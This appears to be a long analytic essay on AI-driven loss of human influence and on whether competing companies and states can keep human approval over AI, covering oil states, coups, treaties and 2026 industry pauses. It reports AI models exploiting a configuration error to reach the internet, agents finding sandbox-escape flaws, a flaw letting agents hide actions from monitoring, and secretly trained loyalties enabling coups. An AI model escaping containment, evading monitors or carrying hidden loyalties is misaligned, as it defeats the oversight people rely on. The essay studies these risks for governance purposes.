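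A healthy state could try to repair a failing economy, for example by taxing the owners of machines and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that this moves the problem from the economy to the state. The government now depends on taxing citizens' earnings, but citizens would then depend on government payments, which a minister could delay to quiet a troublesome city. Laws against machine-made propaganda have a similar drawback, because they give officials more power over what people read. These are good reasons to build safeguards into such remedies but hardly reasons to reject them, since a citizen with a weak vote is still better off with a guaranteed income than without one.

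### What oil money did to democracy

Some governments already fund themselves with money that few of their citizens work to produce. Political scientists call them rentier states because they depend on rents, such as payments from foreigners for oil. If governments serve people mainly because they need their work, rentier states should serve their citizens worse than other states do.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether countries that rely on oil are less democratic. He used 2,183 yearly observations of 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored democracy from 0 to 10 and measured reliance on oil as the value of fuel exports divided by national output. His equation predicts a country's democracy score from its reliance on oil five years earlier. It also accounts for the country's earlier democracy score, income, mineral exports, Muslim population and membership in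 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as well as the calendar year.

Each extra percentage point of reliance on oil lowered the predicted score by about 0.035 points. In the 1990s, fuel exports were worth around 45 per cent of output in Kuwait and Nigeria, which lowered their predicted scores by about 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect.

Exports of food and other farm goods did not lower the score. This is the most interesting result for the argument about machines, because a crop like cocoa also earns foreign money but needs many workers to grow. But Ross notes that money from crops mostly goes to private growers, while governments capture much of the money from oil. The comparison therefore can't show whether democracy benefits from the need for workers or from keeping the money out of the treasury.

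Ross describes several ways oil could hinder democracy. A government with oil money can keep taxes low, which gives people less reason to demand a say in how it spends. It can also buy support with jobs and subsidies, or pay for larger security forces. Oil-based growth may also fail to bring the social changes that tend to produce democracy. The tax explanation is disputed. The political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had led people to demand accountable government, although heavy taxes had provoked revolts.

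It is harder to tell whether oil makes countries less democratic or is simply found in countries that would have been undemocratic anyway. When Ross controlled for whether a country was in the Middle East or sub-Saharan Africa, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 40 per cent but remained statistically significant. In a footnote, he reports a stricter check, a fixed-effects analysis, which compares each country with itself at other times and so removes any lasting differences between countries such as Kuwait and Denmark. In that analysis, oil had no significant effect.

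Later research has added to this doubt. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on democracy. They used several measures of democracy and several methods for following countries over time. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo had also challenged the idea of an oil curse in 2011, with evidence on how countries changed over long periods.

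Norway is the usual counter-example. Its fuel exports were worth 13 per cent of output in 1995, yet Ross sees no discernible harm to democracy there, or in Britain or the United States. His equation partly explains why. When a country of 20 million people finds oil worth $10 billion a year, its predicted democracy score falls by 0.93 points if its average income was $800, but by only 0.16 if it was $8,000, mainly because the same oil is a much smaller part of a richer economy. Norway was also a democracy before it found oil, so voters could decide what to do with the money.

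The studies that follow countries over time are more relevant, because the worry is that existing democracies will change. They weaken the claim that a government abandons its citizens whenever it finds another source of income. But every oil state still needs people. Kuwait needs clerks and police, and most of Norway's economy has nothing to do with oil. Oil has only made governments need people somewhat less, so its history can't show what would happen if a government hardly needed them at all.

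### Soldiers, pensioners and the vote

Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens. Governments that wanted a motivated army drawn from the whole population had a reason to extend political rights, and those that wanted skilled workers had a reason to build schools. Kulveit and colleagues say that autocrats' investment in education in South Korea and Taiwan helped bring about democracy two generations later.

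Military service is loosely linked to the vote, and being needed as soldiers may help people win rights. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting young men for the war in Vietnam. But the Soviet Union conscripted millions of men without giving them a free election, and most democracies gave women the vote without conscripting them.

Pensioners are a better example for those who think rights can outlast economic need. Most retired people do no paid work and would be of little use to an army, but politicians court them because they vote. Their votes count as much as anyone else's, and a court will enforce their pensions whether or not anyone needs their skills. If everyone retired tomorrow, they would all still have a vote, and anyone who wanted to govern would still have to win a majority.

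Pensioners are an imperfect comparison because they live among workers, who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. A government that cancelled pensioners' votes would face strikes, and soldiers might refuse to break up protests. If everybody had retired, nobody could protect them by refusing to work.

Even if the economy no longer needed their work, people would keep considerable protection if other people still ran the elections, courts, police and army and took the constitution seriously. The order in which machines take over jobs may therefore matter more than how many they take over. For example, citizens could be safer in a country that automated its factories but not its police than in one that did the reverse.

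### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states rich in resources such as oil neglect their citizens because their wealth doesn't come from taxing citizens' work. By the same reasoning, they argue, companies and governments that earned their income from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do, would have a reason to stop investing in people.

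Drago and Laine also fear that the current distribution of power would become permanent. A bottle company has a reason to train a gifted apprentice from a poor family, because she may one day run the furnace better than anyone else. If a machine already runs it better, she loses that chance to advance, while the owner's children keep their advantages. Their remedy is to deliberately develop technology that keeps people relevant.

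The comparison with oil exaggerates the danger in one respect. Oil is found in a few places, and a government that controls the wells collects the rent. AI may be easier to supply. Suppose a task is worth $10 to a customer and costs $1 to run. A monopolist can charge almost $10, and a ruler who controls the monopoly can live on the difference. If ten companies offer equally good models, competition may push the price close to $1, leaving customers with most of the gain. The resource curse therefore depends on a few firms or officials controlling the supply.

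In other respects, the comparison with oil understates the risk from AI. Oil can pay for a police force, but people still have to do the work, whereas AI could patrol streets and read millions of letters itself. Rents can also dry up, and rulers may then need their people again. Ross cites a study of Jordan, where a fall in foreign aid and in money sent home by workers abroad led to stronger demands for representation in the 1980s. A government supported by machines might rarely face such a loss of income. Both differences make it easier for a ruler to do without the public, so even a finding that oil never harmed democracy would reassure us only a little about AI.

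### A coup with obedient machines

The danger discussed so far is gradual neglect. A small group could also take power deliberately, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI would make this easier. They note that even today's dictators rely on other people, because armies need personnel and governments need civil servants.

Suppose a president who has lost an election wants to close parliament and needs all 20 military commanders to obey. If each has an 80 per cent chance of obeying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them obey is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. If machines that always obey replace 18 of them, the chance rises to 0.8², or 64 per cent. Real commanders watch one another, so their choices aren't independent, and a coup can gather support quickly once it seems to be winning. Even so, replacing commanders with obedient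 machines leaves fewer people who could refuse.

Davidson and colleagues describe other routes to a coup besides replacing staff. Someone at an AI company might train a hidden loyalty into a model that the army later adopts. The model could pass its tests and serve the army well for years, then obey that person during a coup. Or senior officials and company leaders might keep the best systems for themselves, so that nobody else could match their planning or their cyberattacks. Davidson and colleagues consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of advanced AI projects the most likely to attempt a coup, and think it could happen even in an established democracy. Past coups are only a rough guide, because they have in mind AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as planning and cyberattack.

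The first five premises of the disconnection argument, from narrow machines to separate failures, could all be true in the president's coup. Most people would still have no control, because the person who could turn off the machines would be using them against the public, as Wiener feared in 1950.

A more effective shutdown switch could make matters worse. An official with the power to shut down AI systems in an emergency might use that power on the eve of an election against a newspaper or an opposition party that relied on those systems. Both American shutdown proposals would let an order take effect before a court reviewed it. That makes sense when an AI system is the threat, but it gives little protection against an official who misuses the power.

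To reduce the risk, Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to enforce rules against misuse, check their models for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several different bodies. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI and to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. If an army bought equal numbers of machines from four suppliers, a conspirator who had corrupted one supplier would control a quarter of the machines and have to contend with the rest. But the army would have to test four systems instead of one, and sharing powerful models widely makes them harder to shut down if they misbehave. Keeping people in some of the 20 commands would be simpler, as long as a government intent on a coup could not quietly replace them.

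### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual disempowerment is implausible as a smooth, uncontested process. He mainly objects that such scenarios include the feedback that would worsen disempowerment but omit the feedback that would slow it. People appear in them as onlookers, although new technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers demanded limits on AI in their 2023 strike.

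This disagreement matters because resistance could determine whether people lose some or all of their influence. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence on a 100-point scale, and each point lost in one year leads to the loss of another *r* points in the next, for example through lobbying by automated firms. If *r* is below 1, the total loss is 10/(1 − *r*), which is 20 points when *r* is 0.5. If *r* is 1 or more, the losses continue until no influence is left. Now suppose protests and new laws reduce *r* by *b*. If *r* starts at 1.1, people lose everything without resistance, 50 points when *b* is 0.3, and about 17 points when *b* is 0.7.

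Jedlička is right that leaving out *b* can change the answer completely. But nobody has measured either number, and his examples suggest *b* is not always large. He accepts that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. A strike also works only while an employer needs the strikers, and automation removes that need. Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to weaken further as automated security forces learn to predict and stop unrest. If they are right, people who want to resist have a strong reason to do so early.

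Jedlička suggests that a prediction of an AI takeover could prevent the takeover, if enough people believed it and forced governments to restrict the machines first. This is the reverse of a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He calls a sudden social change caused by the expectation of a technological one a "social singularity". People could force restrictions through votes as well as strikes, and they can vote even when their work is not needed.

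Jedlička doesn't claim that the result would be peaceful or favourable. People whose jobs depend on AI companies, or who have grown attached to AI companions, might defend the machines against people who had lost work to them. A government might crush a revolt and come out stronger. He also allows that disempowerment could proceed for a long time, much as the gradual scenarios describe, before unrest suddenly interrupted it.

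He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, because countries' starting conditions differ so much. The European Union has stricter rules on AI and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Communist Party tightly controls how Chinese companies use AI. This is a fair objection to any single forecast for the whole world. However, a party's control over AI counts as human control only in the sense that the president's coup did.

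### Measuring influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure whether people are losing influence, though they don't report results. For the economy, they would measure AI's share of output separately from the shares of labour and capital, the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would track how much of what people read and watch is still made by people. For the state, they suggest tracking the complexity of new laws and the part AI plays in courts, policy and security.

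Some of these would be better warnings than the figures governments already collect. The labour share, for example, measures what people are paid, not what they decide. A manager who approves whatever her software recommends earns the same salary as one who reads every contract. At the software company He and colleagues studied, human review declined even as the number of reviewers grew, so a count of employees would have wrongly suggested that review was increasing.

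Other measures can mislead. A law may be hard to understand because lobbyists wrote it, with no machine involved, and an official could meet a target for human decisions just by signing more forms. A more direct test would be to track how often citizens, courts or elected officials succeed when they try to reverse an automated system's actions, and how long it takes. A falling success rate would show that people were losing effective control, even if they all kept the formal right to object.

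### Keeping people necessary, or keeping them in charge

If institutions serve people because they need their work, one remedy is to preserve that need. A country could reserve certain posts for people, starting with judges, election officials and the officers who command police and soldiers. It would pay more for slower work, but only in a small part of the economy. Reserving factory jobs would cost far more and protect people less, because a government can do without many manufactured goods more easily than it can do without an army.

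Another remedy is to strengthen the kinds of influence people can have even when their work isn't needed. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, laws and official decisions that people can understand without help, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. A delegate might read a 900-page bill overnight and tell a tenant which clause would raise her rent. But she would then have to trust the delegate and the company that trained it, for much the same reasons she now has to trust the state.

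They would also restrict what AI may own and require people to oversee critical decisions, but they regard such limits mostly as stopgaps. Each limit sacrifices something valuable, so companies have a reason to get round it. They say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. 80,000 Hours is very unsure how likely the problem is, and mentions the hope that advanced AI would help people solve it.

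A country that kept people in its courts and military command might protect its own citizens well. But if its rivals gained enough by automating those roles, the most powerful economies could end up being those whose people had the least say.

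## Can competing firms and states keep limits on machine autonomy?

Competing firms and states can give up human control even when all of them would prefer that everyone kept it, because each gains by dropping it whatever the others do. A rule against dropping it works only if someone detects breaches and can impose penalties that outweigh the gain.

### Two bottle companies

Suppose two bottle companies use AI agents to buy materials and win customers, and a person at each company approves every important step. Approval slows the agents down, so a company that drops it can take business from one that doesn't. If both drop it, neither gains customers, and both pay for mistakes that a person would have caught. The table gives their monthly earnings in millions of dollars, with company A's first.

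| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| A drops approval | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

A earns 2 more by dropping approval than by keeping it, whatever B does. A earns 12 instead of 10 if B keeps approval, and 6 instead of 4 if B drops it. The same is true for B, so both drop approval and earn 6 each, although they could have earned 10 each by keeping it.

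Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even when neither manager is reckless or mistaken. Promises don't help, because a company that trusts its rival's promise still earns more by breaking its own.

A fine can change the result. If regulators detect a breach with probability *q* and charge a fine *F*, a company does better by keeping approval when the expected fine, *qF*, is more than 2. With a fine of 5, regulators must detect more than 40 per cent of breaches. A fine of 20 would work with any detection rate above 10 per cent, but a company that earns 12 a month might go bankrupt before paying it.

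The companies could also police each other, since they compete every month. Suppose each keeps approval until it discovers that the other has dropped it, and then drops it for good. A company that cheats earns 12 a month until its rival finds out and 6 a month afterwards. If it values next month's earnings at 90 per cent of this month's, cheating for *k* months before discovery pays only when 0.9^*k* is less than one-third, so the cheating must go undiscovered for at least 11 months. A rival that would find out sooner can deter cheating without a regulator.

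This threat is weaker when there are many companies. If each company independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is 90 per cent with two companies but only 36 per cent with 20.

### What an inspector would have to see

An inspector can easily check that a company has an approval button, but it is harder to check that anyone thinks before pressing it. A clerk who approves 500 orders an hour complies with a rule that a person must approve every order, yet she spends about seven seconds on each. The inspector would need records that the company cannot edit, showing what the agent proposed, what the clerk saw, how long she took and whether her refusals took effect. He could also plant bad orders and count how many she stops.

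Inspections also have to be frequent or fines large. If an inspector visits the bottle company in one randomly chosen month out of four and always recognises a breach, the fine has to be more than 8. If he recognises only half the breaches, it has to be more than 16, which exceeds the company's best monthly earnings.

AI developers are harder to inspect because they use powerful models internally before releasing them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which also evaluates AI safety, found a flaw that agents at OpenAI could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A developer may therefore break its own limits without knowing. Governments know even less, and IANS's *US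 AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026) describes how the US government increasingly depends on private firms to assess and control powerful systems.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has gone furthest in writing human oversight into law. Article 14 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

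- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely with a button or a similar procedure.

The Article requires that people be able to intervene, but it generally doesn't require them to approve each decision. One exception is for systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A bottle company's purchasing agent would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

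Some of these duties are easier to inspect than others. An official can test a stop button by pressing it, but can't easily tell whether an overseer is "aware" of relying too much on a machine. Awareness may not help much, since participants in Shaw and Nave's study still deferred to a faulty chatbot when the researchers told them how they were doing.

The fines could be large enough to deter breaches. A developer that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €30 million. If regulators caught 40 per cent of breaches and always charged the maximum, the expected fine would be €12 million, enough to deter a breach that earned the company less.

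But the duties for most high-risk uses, which were due to start in August 2026, will now start in December 2027. The official reason was that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready. That is a fair reason to wait, but the delay also lets companies ignore Article 14 for another 16 months without penalty under the Act.

### Pledges and pauses

AI companies' best-known promises are about when to stop developing a model, not who approves its actions. The temptation to break them is similar to the temptation to loosen limits on a model's autonomy, because a company that pauses alone may fall behind.

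Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In the two-company game, this was like promising to keep approval whatever the rival did, even if that meant a payoff of 4. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026 dropped that unconditional pledge, so Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is understandable, but a conditional pledge constrains developers least in a close race. If two developers with this policy are level, neither has a significant lead, so neither has to pause.

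OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless paused some of their work later that year. In August, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks. Its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also moved resources to safety. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

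In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its closed research environments. They found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these flaws before resuming training.

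These pauses are evidence that companies sometimes give up an advantage for safety. But they were short, and pausing may have hurt OpenAI less than carrying on, because a model that breaks into other companies' computers exposes its developer to lawsuits and angry customers.

### Agreeing to slow down

A company that doesn't want to pause alone can ask its rivals to pause too. Such calls included the letter *Pacing the Frontier* and the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September. Amodei wanted independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers all endorsed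 a slower pace within nine hours.

Coordination soon raised problems under competition law. Amodei had written that companies would need a waiver from antitrust rules to coordinate their pace, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that his company would not wait for one. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, using such public statements as evidence of an illegal agreement. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse.

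The legal worry is reasonable even if the companies are sincere. When competitors agree to hold back a product, a judge may find it hard to tell whether they are protecting the public or their profits. A law that imposed the same limit on every developer would avoid this problem because the companies would not need an agreement among themselves.

President Trump preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four layers of control:

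1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, partly to ensure that they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor checks it independently.
4. A committee of independent directors reads the audit reports and makes the company act on them.

None of these requires a person to approve what a model does. The accord also has no formal means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding". In the game's terms, it may raise *q*, the chance that somebody detects a breach, but it sets *F*, the fine, at zero. Being caught could still be expensive, because the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices and could also investigate a company that promised audits and skipped them.

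The signatories met US officials on 3 December to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Their independent directors "will aim to" meet by 31 January as well. Because each company will hire its own auditor, the auditors may feel the same "soft pressure" that METR's Rif Saurous described to California's senators.

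### Asking for a law

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, 11 weeks after the first. By then there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside each company, and suggested that the government be able to block a model's training or release. He also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

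These proposals would add the monitoring and penalties that the accord lacks. Audits and evaluators would make breaches easier to detect, and a company could lose far more if the government blocked its model than it gained from the breach.

Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay. Amodei said the company wanted stronger safeguards first and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. The delay is therefore better evidence of restraint than the summer pauses, although smaller experiments continued and would make up some of the lost time. Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion by selling shares, so it could afford to wait.

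Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded within hours by proposing shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold. Such limits would need an agreed way to measure intelligence, whereas an inspector can check a 60-day wait using dates and a record of which models the developer used.

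David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies that ask for them. He argued that big developers can absorb the fixed costs and small ones can't. If audits cost $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01 per cent of it on them, while one with $10 million would spend half. This is a good argument for exempting small companies or paying for their audits, but a weaker one against auditing the largest. Ya Libnan notes, however, that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter.

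Amodei thinks competition can sometimes strengthen limits. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, he describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Those companies then took more interest in the practice. In the two-company game, suppose keeping approval attracted staff or customers worth 3 a month. If its rival kept approval, a company would earn 13 by keeping it too and 12 by dropping it. If its rival dropped approval, the company would earn 7 by keeping it and 6 by dropping it, so both companies would keep approval without any fine. Thezvi objects that Anthropic sets this example while racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race too.

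### States and weapons

Governments can fine companies that break limits on machine autonomy, but no court can reliably fine a great power. A state also risks more than a company does by keeping a limit alone, because it may lose a war rather than customers.

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not provide for inspections. It may not need any, because a machine that could launch missiles on its own might start a nuclear war by mistake. If each side would be worse off with such a machine even when the other had none, neither has a reason to cheat. The statement therefore doesn't show that rivals will keep a limit when they could gain by breaking it.

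Limits on other autonomous weapons put the countries that accept them at a greater military disadvantage. A drone that must wait for an operator's approval reacts more slowly, and it may be useless if the enemy jams its radio link. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 of them have ratified. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, they agreed to two more years of talks but no binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

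Most countries wanted more. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that 163 states had called in October for negotiations. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) cites campaigners' count of 130 states in favour of a binding agreement and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

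The convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. The willing majority could write its own treaty elsewhere, but it would not bind countries that refused to join.

In September 2026, the United States and China also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its aims included keeping human judgement in control and setting up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

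Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese state news agency gave a more general account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

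Bessent's terms "involved" and "major" are vague. A human would count as "involved" if one officer approved an operation in which a thousand drones then chose their own targets, and a single drone strike might not count as "major". Both countries also continue to compete. The United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting. On 30 September it had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*.

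### Could rivals check each other's weapons?

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, show that nuclear weapons are much easier to inspect than AI systems. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz say that nobody has a comparable way to detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. Two drones may be physically identical even if only one waits for a person's approval, and a software update could remove that step after an inspection.

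One proposal is to start with confidence-building measures, which make military projects more open without limiting them. For example, the incident channel between Washington and Beijing could prevent a war over a misunderstanding without either government having to give up any weapons.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that voluntary industry pauses can't stop states from racing, but that the threat of sabotage might. They expect that if one state tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would attack the project, perhaps by hacking its computers or bombing its data centres. The attack would punish the offender without needing a court. If it did 20 units of harm to the offender and cheating brought a gain of 2, rivals would have to detect only one attempt in ten to cancel the expected gain.

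The threat of attack is better suited to preventing a single huge project than to keeping people in charge of ordinary weapons. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't show whether a person has to approve what a weapon does. A state might also attack a harmless project by mistake, and the victim might retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues describe AI-enabled weapons as increasingly essential to military strength, so their strategy would leave much of the arms race in place.

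### Visible breaches or cheap promises?

One reading of this record is that limits hold where rivals are few and can see each other's breaches. The missile treaty supports this reading because it had two main parties and compliance could be tested physically. The American rule on brokers' financial limits, under which Knight Capital paid $12 million, also supports it. Although there are thousands of brokers, their orders leave records and one regulator can punish them all. If this reading is right, better inspection could greatly strengthen limits on AI, because only a few companies and two countries lead its development.

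On a more pessimistic reading, firms and states weaken or drop any limit that puts them at a disadvantage. Anthropic's revised pledge supports this view, as does American and Russian resistance to binding rules on autonomous weapons. New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, is a difficult case for optimists. It had only two parties, and their weapons were far easier to count than approvals are, yet it expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

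The pessimistic reading fits more of the recent cases, but not all of them. OpenAI stopped training for 11 days, and Anthropic postponed a model for at least six weeks without an incident forcing it to. Companies and states seem willing to accept small sacrifices for human control, especially when they fear the machine themselves.

The loss from keeping human approval may not stay small, however, because faster machines could do more in the time they spend waiting for a person. If the gain from dropping approval in the two-company game rose from 2 to 6, a fine of 5 would not deter either company even if inspectors caught every breach.
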